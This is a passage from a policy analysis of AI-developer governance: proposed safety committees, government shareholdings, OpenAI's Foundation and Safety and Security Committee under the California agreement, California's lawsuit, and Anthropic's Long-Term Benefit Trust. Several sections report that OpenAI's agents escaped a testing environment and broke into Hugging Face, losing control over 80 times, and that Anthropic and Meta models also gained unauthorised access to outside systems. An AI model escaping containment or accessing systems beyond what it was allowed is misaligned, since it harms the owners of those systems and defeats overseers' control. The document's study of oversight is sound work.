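The committee would need a boundary as clear as the one classification provides. The agreement could list which decisions count as safety decisions, including changes to capability thresholds, internal use or release of a model above a threshold, and reductions in monitoring. An outside body, like the Assessor in the consent clause, would have to interpret the list, so that management couldn't bypass the committee by calling a new model an update.

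Finding committee members would be harder for frontier AI than for defence. Many retired officers and officials know how to protect secrets and have never worked for the contractor in question. Far fewer people understand frontier models well, and many of those have worked for a developer, own its shares or hope to join one. If members had to be completely independent, the committee might not be able to understand the evidence. A more workable rule might admit former employees of other developers if they had sold their shares and accepted a ban on returning, much as Sanders's bill does for commissioners.

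The rule on the security officer would be easier to apply to an AI developer. The developer's head of safety could report to the committee as well as to the chief executive, and the company would need the chair's agreement to replace that person. This would impose little burden and give the committee a source of information inside the company. It would also cover the routine decisions that a board rarely sees.

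The annual report would be too slow for a safety committee, which would need to hear about a serious incident within hours and see the case for a release before executives approved it. The committee would also need the power to halt a release or a training run until the full board had met. A defence committee can rely on the agency's threat to withdraw a clearance, but an AI developer without classified contracts has nothing similar to lose. The safety committee's members would also need a firmer duty than the "best efforts" that the government's draft agreements asked for, according to the Defense Security Service.

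It is hard to say how well the defence committees work, because they report violations to the agency and not to the public. Their aim is also easier than AI safety in one respect, because their members all know that a foreign parent shouldn't read American secrets, whereas reasonable directors could disagree about whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable.

### When the owner is also the regulator

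In July 2026, OpenAI was offering the government a 5% stake while the White House was deciding when the company could release its most powerful models widely. Axios pointed out that a stake would give the government a vested interest in that decision. In an earlier article, *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026), Axios calculated that even 2% of a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion, which gives officials a reason to help the company grow.

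If the government owned 5% of OpenAI and delayed a model, and OpenAI's value then fell by a tenth, the government would lose about $4.3 billion on paper. That is small relative to the federal budget and would be a poor reason to release a dangerous model. The political damage might matter more, since a president who had presented the shares as a gift to the public would have to explain why they had lost value.

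Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, told CBS News that the government is supposed to be a neutral referee but now has "a personal stake in the teams" and could favour companies it partly owns over their competitors. OpenAI's plan for equal stakes in all the leading developers would reduce favouritism among them, but it might put a small rival, or a developer that refused to hand over shares, at a greater disadvantage.

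The American Action Forum, another free-market group, worries instead that the government would treat competing companies too much alike. Federal law bars one person from serving as a director of two competitors. Sanders's commission could appoint different people to each board, but they would all have the same goals, and the group's *An End to AI Competition* argues that they would tend to vote the same way. The bill forbids the commission from using its votes in a way that coordinates rivals' conduct, but the group doubts that anyone could enforce this.

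Enforcing the ban might also do harm. Developers say that competition makes it hard to slow down alone, so a body with half the votes at each developer could be most useful by making them all wait. If the commission voted for the same three-month delay at OpenAI and Anthropic, a court might well find that it had coordinated competitors. The bill would need an exception for published safety rules that apply equally to every company.

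Non-voting shares are one of several ways to reduce the conflict between owning and regulating. They would address the American Action Forum's objection, because the government could not put its directors in every boardroom. But the government would still have a profit motive, and it would have no voting rights, the only part of a shareholding that could help with safety.

A separate fund would be better, provided that the officials who review models don't manage it or depend on it for their budgets. The current portfolio has no such structure. Jonathan Hillman of the Council on Foreign Relations told Mint that it has "many dealmakers and no chief investment officer". Sanders's commission would be more independent, though it would sit inside the Treasury Department and the president would appoint its members.

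Paying the profits to the public could spread the conflict of interest from officials to voters. Sanders's office estimates that a yearly payout of 5% from a $7 trillion fund could give everyone in America more than $1,000. If a strict safety rule cut the companies' value by a tenth, each person would lose about $100 a year. The bill would calculate the payout from the fund's average value over a single year, so people would feel the loss quickly. One precedent the bill lists is Alaska's oil fund, which paid residents $3,284 each in 2022 and $1,312 the year after. An average over five or ten years would reduce the effect of any one safety decision on the next payout.

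The bill also prohibits payouts that would require the fund to sell shares. Fast-growing companies often pay no dividends, and Lichtenberg cites internal projections that OpenAI would lose $14 billion in 2026. The commission might therefore have to press the companies for cash, or Congress would have to find the money elsewhere. Pressing a developer for cash could leave it short of money when it decides how much to spend on safety, which a regulator should want to avoid.

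Sanders would answer that founders and investors already profit from these decisions when a model goes on sale, while most of the public has no vote on the risk. An active public owner would at least have a legal duty to consider safety, and could replace directors who ignored it. This is a fair argument against leaving control where it is, and the only reply that treats a shareholding as a way to make AI safer. But one commission would have to protect the public from the same companies whose share prices determine what the public receives. A vetted safety committee avoids that conflict because the government can approve its members without owning shares.

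## OpenAI's nonprofit shareholder and the state attorneys general

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) does not answer to the company's investors. It belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. In 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware got OpenAI to put the committee's main powers in writing. Their influence came from charity law, and they neither owned shares nor chose any of the committee's members.

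### Why two states had a say

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit with a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that outperforms people at most valuable work, benefits all of humanity. The nonprofit added a for-profit business in 2019 and kept control of it. *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by Not For Private Gain, recounts that in December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end that control. The business would run itself as a public benefit corporation (PBC), and the nonprofit would spend its money on health care, education and science. Not For Private Gain is a coalition of campaigners and lawyers who opposed the plan and still criticise the result.

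A charity's directors manage assets meant for the public. If they do it badly, state attorneys general can sue them, but members of the public usually can't. California's attorney general has this role under a statute that also covers nonprofits from other states that do business or hold assets in California, according to the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of Delaware nonprofits, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

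Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, began a review in October 2024, when news of the plan came out. She hired independent lawyers and a financial adviser, Moelis & Company. She and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, pressed OpenAI to leave the nonprofit in charge, and in May 2025 OpenAI agreed. Bonta's office signed the memorandum on 27 October, and Jennings published a similar list of commitments the next day. In return, neither objected to the restructuring. Bonta said the concessions ensured that "safety will be prioritized" and that OpenAI would stay in California (California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025)).

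The two states had the most bargaining power before the deal closed, as the US government did with General Motors and U.S. Steel. OpenAI needed to attract investors, and a lawsuit from either state could have delayed the deal for years. Bonta and Jennings used that power to change who would control the company, which would have been hard afterwards.

### Class N shares and six reserved matters

The Foundation controls the company, now called OpenAI Group PBC, through a special class of stock called Class N. As long as the Foundation holds this stock, its board alone appoints the company's directors and can also remove them. This power does not depend on the Foundation's financial stake, which was 26% at the time of the restructuring. Only the Foundation's board can decide to give up the Class N shares.

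Other shareholders have no say in appointing directors but can remove some of them. According to Not For Private Gain, removal takes a two-thirds vote and is limited to a third of the board in any 12 months. If votes followed the original stakes and the Foundation opposed a removal, about nine-tenths of the other shares would have to support it. The Foundation would then choose the replacement, so investors could remove a director who delayed a profitable model but could not install one who would approve it. Not For Private Gain objects that giving other shareholders any power to remove directors weakens the Foundation's control.

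Paragraph 7 of the California Department of Justice's memorandum lists six steps that the company may not take without the Foundation's written approval:

- amend its corporate governance guidelines
- change the mission stated in its charter
- sell itself or its material assets, or agree to
- issue more Class N shares
- create or issue other shares that vote on the election of directors, with exceptions for one class, mainly when the company uses it to pay for acquisitions
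- change its charter or bylaws, including through a merger, in a way that particularly harms the holder of the Class N shares.

The list resembles Rolls-Royce's more than U.S. Steel's. It protects the Foundation's control and the company's purpose, and leaves prices, products and suppliers to managers. The reference to mergers prevents investors from using a merger to remove a charter right. All six steps are rare and most would be hard to undo, so they are matters of policy rather than operations. The list omits model releases because a separate contract covers them.

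These rights may soon matter more. OpenAI filed preliminary paperwork for a stock market listing in June 2026, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI files paperwork opening the door to becoming a publicly traded company* (2026). A listing could involve new voting shares or a rewritten charter, and the Foundation would have to approve some of those changes. The memorandum makes no exception for a listing, so the Class N rights should last as long as the Foundation keeps the shares. Not For Private Gain (2026) calls on OpenAI to confirm publicly that these rights and the SSC's contract will survive a listing.

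### The mission-only clause

A PBC's directors normally balance purpose and profit. Paragraph 8 requires OpenAI's charter to make an exception for safety and security issues, on which directors must consider only the mission and "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any ...".

Suppose that releasing a model six weeks early would earn the company $1 billion and slightly raise the chance of a serious cyberattack. The directors of an ordinary PBC could count the $1 billion as a reason for the early release, but OpenAI's directors cannot.

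The clause also excludes the Foundation's gains, since the Foundation is a stockholder too. Its stake was worth close to $200 billion by September 2026, so a 10% fall in the company's value would cost it about $20 billion that it could otherwise give away. The Foundation is also entitled to extra shares if the company's share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain warns that this could bias the committee towards speed. Under paragraph 8, the Foundation's gains would be an improper reason to approve a model, but it would be very hard to prove that a director had acted on them.

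The clause limits which reasons directors can consider but does not determine what they decide. "Benefits all of humanity" is a broad aim, and a director could sincerely believe that an early release would help hospitals find security flaws or keep OpenAI ahead of a less careful rival. A director could also argue that OpenAI needs the revenue to continue its mission. That argument reintroduces financial considerations, and a court might struggle to distinguish it from an honest view of what the mission requires.

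A tax filing that OpenAI released in November 2025 dropped the word "safely" from its statement of the mission, though all its earlier filings had included it, Fortune (2026) reported. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review for the agreement's first anniversary, treats this as removing safety from the mission. The change probably has less legal effect than the review suggests, because under paragraph 3 the mission that counts is the one in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation. The Delaware Department of Justice describes that mission as including "safe development and distribution" of the technology. To narrow the directors' duty, the company would have to change its charter, which needs the Foundation's approval and notice to both states.

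A bigger weakness is that the memorandum does not define "safety and security". Everything the SSC does counts as safety and security, but the SSC's remit depends on the same undefined words. The phrase clearly covers a decision to halt a model that could design a weapon. It is less clear whether it covers a contract with the Pentagon, lobbying against a safety law, or a plan to save computing costs by monitoring fewer training runs. Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI has not publicly explained how it interprets the phrase. If executives treat a question as commercial, directors can again consider profit, and the SSC might never see the question.

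### What the committee can do

Paragraph 9 requires the company to sign a contract with the Foundation that gives the SSC "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The right must be consistent with the committee's practice before the restructuring. The committee's authority comes from a resolution that the nonprofit's board passed in September 2024, which covers "overseeing and reviewing the safety and security processes and practices" used in developing and deploying models.

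OpenAI has published neither the resolution nor the contract, so outsiders don't know which steps need approval, how long the committee has to answer, or whether the company may go ahead without an answer. However, OpenAI must send the contract and any material amendments to California's attorney general.

Under paragraph 11 the committee can require safeguards, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even when the company's own thresholds would allow the release. This protects against a badly chosen threshold or a test that missed something. For example, if a model fell just short of the High threshold in biology, the committee could still require stronger safeguards or block its release.

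The committee can therefore overrule a general policy in a particular case without first setting a rule of its own. Golden shares caused trouble when governments had this kind of discretion. The discretion is easier to defend here because the committee belongs to the body that controls the company, and its members owe their duty to a stated mission. But the company still has little way to predict what the committee will accept, and the public can't judge whether the committee is too lenient.

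The committee's power to halt is clearest for releases. The memorandum does not expressly let it stop a training run or an internal test of an unreleased model. The committee may well have more power than the memorandum states, because its oversight covers development as well as deployment, and "mitigation measures" could include better isolation or closer monitoring during training and testing. Whether it can intervene before release matters because OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during testing.

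Under paragraph 10, the committee's chair, currently the computer scientist Zico Kolter, must be a director of the Foundation but not of the company. He may attend all meetings of the company's board and its committees, and he receives the information its directors regularly receive, along with anything else they are given about safety and security. This gives him access comparable to a company director's, but executives usually make their decisions before he or the directors hear about them.

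Paragraph 13 may be more useful. It lets the Foundation ask the company for staff, research and access to models to support its mission, and the company must provide, free of charge, what is reasonable. If they disagree about what the Foundation reasonably needs, the Foundation's board decides. The committee could use this to borrow engineers or have its own tests run on a model. Engineers on loan might be reluctant to criticise their employer, so the Foundation would still need some staff of its own.

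### Notice and leverage for the attorneys general

The attorneys general have no vote on any release. Under the California Department of Justice's memorandum, members of the Foundation's Mission and Strategy Committee must be available to meet Bonta's office twice a year, and senior company staff every quarter, or more often if needed. OpenAI must help set the agenda and supply timely information about its operations and its progress towards the mission.

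The Foundation must also give California 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control of the company, a change to its mission, a material reduction in the Class N rights, or a move of either headquarters out of California. The notice does not count as filed until it includes all the material facts, so OpenAI can't start the 21-day period with a vague letter. The attorney general may hire experts to review these transactions, and the Foundation must pay their reasonable costs. Delaware is also entitled to advance notice of significant changes in governance.

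To block a step, California's attorney general has to persuade the Foundation or go to court. Unlike Belgium's energy minister, the attorney general can't block it just by objecting within the 21 days.

| Decision | Foundation | SSC | California's attorney general |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointing company directors | Decides | No formal role | Notice if the right is to change |
| Changing the company's mission | Must approve | No formal role | 21 days' notice |
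| Selling control of the company | Must approve | No formal role | 21 days' notice |
| Changing the SSC's authority | Board decides | Subject of the change | Advance notice of material changes |
| Releasing a model | Acts through the SSC | May require safeguards or halt it | No notice and no vote |
| Training and internal testing | Acts through the SSC | Oversight, with unpublished limits | No notice and no vote |

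The notice and the meetings carry weight because the attorneys general can sue. Disputes under the memorandum go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and the agreement ends only if both sides consent in writing. The attorneys general can also sue the Foundation's directors under charity law for breaching their duties. Not For Private Gain argues that this would let the attorneys general intervene if the SSC allowed the release of a dangerous model for commercial reasons.

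Such a case would be hard to win in time to stop a release. The state gets no warning of a release, would need evidence of why the committee approved it, and might not obtain that evidence until long after customers had the model. The possibility of a lawsuit is more useful before the release, because committee members who know that the state may later demand the minutes have a reason to ask better questions.

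California also kept some ability to reopen the deal. Bonta agreed not to object on the condition that OpenAI's information was accurate and complete, and he reserved all the state's rights. If OpenAI had hidden something important, the state could argue that its promise not to object no longer applied. A court would be reluctant to unwind the restructuring after investors had relied on it, so the threat of reopening the deal probably gets weaker every year.

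### The committee's first year

Most of what the public knows about the committee's work comes from Kolter's testimony in May 2026 in *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. Kolter said the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models". Many other times, it had asked for information or more data before its final review, which also led to delays. He said nobody had pushed back, according to Not For Private Gain, which cites the trial transcript.

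This testimony is the best evidence that the committee's power is real. It also suggests that much of the committee's influence comes from asking for more data, which takes little effort and is hard for executives to refuse. In the quoted passages, Kolter did not say which models the committee had delayed, for how long or why. It is also unclear how many of the delays came after the restructuring, since the committee is older than the memorandum. If nobody pushed back, the committee may have been persuasive, or the delays may have been too short to bother the company. There has not yet been a public case in which the company badly wanted to release a model and the committee refused.

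*Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) argues that the leading AI companies' legal structures make little difference because all of them eventually choose money over their mission when the two conflict. The delays count against the strongest version of that claim, but they do not settle the matter, since a company can lose a few weeks without giving up much profit.

Until September 2026, Kolter was the only Foundation director who did not also sit on the company's board. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined in July, sit on both boards, and each runs a company that is a significant OpenAI customer. *OpenAI Report Card* also points to OpenAI's $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras, in which Altman and another director, Adam D'Angelo, own shares.

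Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also direct the company, which weakens the Foundation's main way of enforcing its rights. If the company released a model that the SSC had refused to approve, the Foundation could sue the company under their contract or replace its directors. Those nine would then have to sue a company they run or vote to remove themselves. They have separate duties to each organisation, and the memorandum requires annual training on those duties, which may help them notice a conflict but doesn't remove it.

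The Foundation had promised both states that within a year it would appoint a second director who would serve only on its own board. It chose Paul Christiano in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. Christiano had led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend, from 2017 to 2021. He later founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center and evaluated frontier models for the US government. He joined the SSC and became a non-voting observer on the company's board. The Foundation described him as "an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate".

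*OpenAI Report Card* acknowledges that the appointment met the minimum requirement but suggests that OpenAI made it for publicity after the Hugging Face incident. Even if so, the appointment gives the committee a second member who understands the evidence and doesn't also answer to the company's investors. But it also limited Christiano's work for the government. He remained a senior adviser at its testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but withdrew there from all matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

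In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the OpenAI Foundation had anyone dedicated to helping the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) oversee the company, although the Foundation had hired several people to make grants. The Foundation also had no chief executive. Bret Taylor, who chairs the boards of both the Foundation and the company, testified in *Musk v. Altman* that the company "does AI research and ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization".

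The coalition took this as a sign that OpenAI had lost sight of the nonprofit's job. Taylor's answer can be read more kindly, since the question was about safety researchers and it makes sense for the company to do the daily safety work while the committee reviews it. But a committee of part-time directors with no staff would depend almost entirely on the people it is supposed to oversee.

The SSC's role before the Hugging Face incident is unknown. OpenAI has said the SSC oversaw the investigation afterwards, but has not disclosed whether anyone had told the committee about earlier failures to contain models. The committee's approval right was of little use if nobody had, because the committee had no occasion to use it. If the committee had been told, the public would want to know what it did.

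**The annual report.** Paragraph 17 requires the company to publish a report at least once a year demonstrating its progress towards the mission. The restructuring's first anniversary passed in late October 2026, and OpenAI does not appear to have published one by early December. Not For Private Gain had asked for the report to include eight things, among them the meaning of "safety and security", the times the SSC had delayed a model, and the committee's budget and staff. The memorandum requires none of these details. A report on ChatGPT's benefits to students and doctors might satisfy its wording without mentioning the SSC.

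OpenAI says the arrangement works as designed. Its *Built to benefit everyone* states that the Foundation controls the business and that both have the same mission. The Foundation credits the attorneys general with helping to strengthen its governance. This account is accurate on paper, and critics accept that OpenAI has kept many of its formal promises. But they doubt whether the Foundation uses its control independently, and nobody can judge that properly while the committee's contract and most of its decisions stay secret.

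### California's lawsuit

The Hugging Face incident led California to act against the company it had cleared a year earlier. Bonta's office opened a formal investigation and served a subpoena, a legal demand for information, in late September 2026 (California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026)). On 16 November it sued in San Francisco Superior Court. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names as defendants the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC, and up to 100 people or organisations that the state may identify later.

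The state accuses OpenAI of using a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew were dangerous, while assuring the public that it had strict controls. It alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs that its AI agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. According to the complaint, OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that these were not 80 attacks on other companies.

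California makes two legal claims. The first is under its Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. This claim covers OpenAI's allegedly misleading statements and its agents' access to other people's systems. The second is public nuisance, an old claim against conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people. States have more often used it against problems such as pollution. California argues that the possible harm from unsafe testing outweighs the testing's social value.

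The state wants court orders that would change how OpenAI works. It also wants OpenAI to return money obtained through unfair competition, give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and pay penalties of $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both defendants, the penalties would total only $400,000. Counting every customer who relied on a misleading statement could make them far higher. Orders to change how OpenAI tests models would probably matter more to the company than penalties of either size.

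OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he also said that OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards and published technical and independent reports, and that it would continue to work constructively with Bonta's office. He is partly right about other laboratories, since models from Anthropic and Meta have also gained unauthorised access to outside systems. But that would be a weak defence if the court found that OpenAI had misled people about its own precautions. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

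### Why the state used general law

Neither claim depends on the memorandum, and the complaint's opening paragraphs do not mention it. California could have brought the same two claims against a developer with no nonprofit and no special shares. The memorandum does not bar either claim, because its paragraph 23 preserves all of each side's rights in any other litigation.

The state has not explained the choice, but the memorandum would have been a difficult basis for this case. Most of its promises concern who may make decisions and what they may consider. To prove a breach of the mission-only clause, Bonta would have to show that directors had considered profit when making a safety decision. If engineers made the relevant decisions without asking the board, there might be no decision by the directors to examine. Under the Unfair Competition Law, the state can concentrate on what OpenAI told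 the public and what its models did.

General law also offers stronger remedies than the memorandum, which sets no penalties. The attorney general signed the memorandum with the nonprofit, although the text also refers to the nonprofit's subsidiaries. The lawsuit names the operating company directly. The lawsuit can also address the testing of unreleased models, where the committee's powers are least clear.

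The lawsuit raises doubts about whether the memorandum is a reliable way to get information from OpenAI. OpenAI had promised timely information and quarterly meetings with senior staff. Yet the state alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with blog posts, public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to describe all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. If the state's account is right, regular meetings do not guarantee that a company will hand over evidence it would rather withhold. A special shareholder would do better to specify which records it may see and how quickly than to rely on a general promise.

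The memorandum has not necessarily failed, because it was never meant to replace the state's ordinary powers and Bonta may still use it in another case. The SSC can stop a release before anyone is hurt, whereas a lawsuit comes after the harm. The two can also support each other. The complaint alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies, so a company that publishes a safety policy and ignores it may face a claim for misleading the public. This could make voluntary policies easier to enforce, but it also gives developers a reason to promise less.

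Other states can take the same route. In August 2026 a coalition of 15 states led by Iowa demanded answers from OpenAI about the attack (Iowa Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). The Florida Attorney General's Office has also sued the Foundation and the company under the state's consumer protection law. Several states acting at once put more pressure on a developer than one state does, but their courts could issue conflicting orders. A judge who orders OpenAI to monitor its tests "adequately" will also have to decide what is adequate, which is a more operational question than any the memorandum gives to the attorney general.

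The decision to sue the Foundation may have the widest effect on other special shareholders. The Foundation did not run the tests, but it controls the company and its committee oversees safety. If the court holds it responsible, the Foundation will have a strong reason to hire its own experts and ask harder questions. It might also supervise testing in much more detail, which would move it towards managing the company. A foundation offered similar powers at another developer would want to see the ruling before accepting them.

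## Anthropic's trust and its power to choose directors

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) can choose a majority of the company's directors but has no general right to halt anything. Trustees who want more careful testing must therefore rely mainly on choosing directors who will insist on it and replacing those who don't. The OpenAI Foundation can choose OpenAI's directors and can also halt a release through the SSC.

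Anthropic explained its reasons when it announced the trust in 2023. Normally only stockholders can elect, remove or sue a company's directors, who often receive part of their pay in shares. Even at a public benefit corporation, the public can't remove directors who ignore its interests. Anthropic thought this mattered more for AI than for most products, because AI could harm people who had never dealt with the company and so couldn't bargain for better precautions. It therefore made most of the board answerable to the trust, which has no money at stake.

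Anthropic wanted the trustees to focus on extreme events, for example by making sure managers had good reason to test future models for catastrophic risks before trying to be first to market. It did not expect them to intervene in day-to-day decisions or ordinary commercial strategy.

### The trustees

The trust has five seats. Anthropic's board chose the first trustees after a year-long search, and the trustees now choose new ones. Trustees serve one-year terms and have no financial stake in Anthropic. Morley and colleagues explain that trustees must consult the company's directors and chief executive before appointing anyone.

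By October 2026, only the chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity, remained from the original five trustees. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists three others: Richard Fontaine, the head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security. The fifth seat was empty. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge whose appointment Anthropic (2026) announced in January, had already left. Paul Christiano, another original trustee, now sits on OpenAI's SSC.

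Under the trust agreement, the company can enforce the trustees' duties in court, and so can groups of stockholders who have held enough shares for long enough. Members of the public apparently cannot, even though the trust exists partly to protect them. At OpenAI, state attorneys general can enforce the nonprofit's duties on the public's behalf.

### The trust's share and the founders' share

The trust holds a single Class T share, which has no claim on profits and no expiry date. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock market listing, this share lets the trust elect and remove the "Class T directors", who hold a majority of the board's authorised seats. The share generally carries no vote on other matters.

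The seven founders hold a single Class F share through a company called Founder LLC. The share carries 50.1% of general votes and also decides the election of the remaining directors, and issuing more stock can't dilute it. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that any four of the seven can decide how to use it. If they can't form a majority, Founder LLC must split its votes in the same proportions as the public shareholders. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* quotes Anthropic as saying the founders have this power because they are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission".

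| Decision | Trust | Founders | Public shareholders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electing and removing the board majority | Decides alone | No vote | No vote |
| Electing the other directors | No vote | Decide, if four agree | Can't outvote the founders |
| Selling the whole company | Its directors can refuse to propose it | Can vote it down | Can't outvote the founders |
| Dismissing the chief executive | Only through its directors | Only through the directors they elect | No direct say |

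Neither side can sell the company alone, because a merger needs both the board's approval and a stockholder vote. Neither can remove the other's directors. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes that the prospectus gives the trust no direct power to dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei.

The founders' share disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have been left in Founder LLC for 90 days in a row. The Standard reports that the board would then split into three groups of directors with staggered three-year terms, which would slow a hostile takeover. The trust would keep its share, so its influence should grow as the founders leave.

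Anthropic completed its listing on 19 November 2026, selling shares at $83 each. It raised $81 billion (Ortutay, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026), which rose to $93.5 billion after the banks handling the sale used their option to buy more shares (The Korea Times, *Anthropic's post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade*, 2026). Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* shows that the revised prospectus kept the Class T and Class F terms, so the trust kept its main power after the listing.

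Nasdaq, where Anthropic is listed, treats it as a "controlled company" because the trust controls most board seats, and so doesn't require its nominating committee to be fully independent. Anthropic used this exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee, so a power designed to keep directors independent of management has helped give an executive a say in nominations.

### An empty seat on the board

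The trust could at first elect one of five directors, and its share of the board grew in stages. Kingston recounts that in April 2026 the trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Anthropic announced that trust-appointed directors were now a majority.

The majority lasted only weeks, because Jay Kreps, another of the trust's directors, resigned in May. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three by other stockholders. The trust had not replaced Kreps by 7 October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post by a pseudonymous writer. Under the charter then in force, Dario Amodei could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. For more than four months, the trust's directors could therefore have lost a vote on a safety question even if all three agreed. The trustees could have restored the majority at any time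 by electing a replacement.

### Who can change the trust's powers

The original terms allowed three ways of changing the trust's powers. The trustees could agree on a change with the stockholders, or with the directors until the trust gained the right to elect a majority of them. A supermajority of stockholders could also act without the trustees, and the share of votes required rose over time. Reports before the prospectus put that threshold at 85%. In June, Fortune (2026) described the arrangement as a "kill switch".

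The 85% rule probably no longer applies in that form. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, concludes that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. Employees receive Class E shares, which vote only on "certain limited matters", and overruling the trust seems to be one of them. If the threshold were instead 85% of general votes, the founders would start with 50.1% and need about 70% of the remaining votes, most of which could belong to outside investors.

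If Mowshowitz is right, outside investors can no longer abolish the trust alone, which removes one of the oldest worries about it. Amazon and Google, two of Anthropic's largest business partners, hold shares that normally carry no vote. But founders and employees together can now overrule the trustees who oversee their work. Employees may care more about safety than investors do, though many also own valuable stock. OpenAI's staff sided with their chief executive against the board in 2023, so a safeguard that relies on founders and employees disagreeing could fail when it is most needed.

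### What the trustees can do about one decision

Suppose the trustees are worried about a particular model. They have four main powers under the charter and their agreements with the company:

- They receive advance notice of certain major steps. According to loops, these include transferring a sufficiently capable model, or a majority of the shares, to someone else.
- They can request any information or resources reasonably suited to the trust's purpose. The company may withhold confidential customer information, or refuse if the cost would clearly exceed the benefit.
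- They can advise the board and executives, who don't have to follow the advice.
- They can remove the directors they elected and choose others.

Anthropic's safety framework also gives the trust briefings, the right to request an outside review, and the right to approve a Risk Report that relies heavily on the danger from rival models. The approval right lets the trust veto one kind of reasoning, but it comes from a policy that Anthropic revises often, so it is less secure than the voting rights in the charter.

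The board has its own safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official. The trust appointed Narasimhan and almost certainly Liddell too, so it could change the committee by replacing them. Narasimhan has useful experience because he runs a company that must regularly prove its products are safe enough to sell. But neither man is an AI researcher, and a committee of two will depend heavily on Anthropic's staff to explain the evidence.

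Little is known about how the trustees have used their influence beyond choosing directors. According to one account, which originated with the Financial Times, trustees encouraged Anthropic to limit the rollout of its Mythos model. That fits their advisory role, but executives might have limited the rollout anyway. It is also unclear whether the trustees had any part in November's training delay, which Amodei himself announced as a way "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety".

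### Appointment compared with a veto

A veto works faster than appointing a director, who may take months to find and longer to have much effect. But a good director can influence decisions that nobody thought to make subject to a veto. A board can, for example, set rules for testing environments or move money from product development to security.

Choosing directors also takes less technical knowledge. Bernanke doesn't need to know whether a test of hacking ability was sound to judge whether a candidate will keep asking until they get a proper answer. But the directors need to understand the answer, so the trust still has to find some people with technical knowledge or make sure the board can hire them.

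Outsiders can see a formal veto more easily than private advice, because a veto leaves a dated decision that a court can examine, while a conversation between a trustee and a director may leave no record. Removing a director would also become public now that Anthropic is listed, because American public companies must announce such departures within four business days. Investors would immediately ask what had happened, which makes removal a strong signal but also gives trustees a reason to settle disputes privately.

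A veto holder may be more tempted to meddle than a body that chooses directors, because the company keeps bringing it individual decisions. Howard Lutnick could bargain over the Granite City plant because U.S. Steel needed the government's consent to idle it. Anthropic's trustees have fewer occasions to bargain, although the directors they choose know who can remove them, as the chairmen of Britain's nationalised industries did. The company also has influence over the trustees, who depend on it for information and must consult the chief executive on new trustees. So far the trust has been slow to fill seats, which suggests that it is more likely to do too little than to interfere too much.

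### Ten days before a release

Suppose Anthropic plans to release a model in ten days. The trustees have read the Risk Report and think the cybersecurity tests were too weak, but the board is satisfied. The trust elected four of the board's seven members.

On the first day the trustees ask for the full test results and send the board their objections. They also request an outside review, which will probably take longer than ten days. If Anthropic's case relies heavily on the danger from rival models, the trustees can refuse to approve the report and don't need to do anything more. Otherwise the board listens to their objections on the fourth day and keeps to its date, and the company can lawfully go ahead.

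The three directors the trustees didn't elect all favour the release, so a delay needs the support of all four Class T directors. If all four favour the release, the trustees must find four replacements in less than a week.

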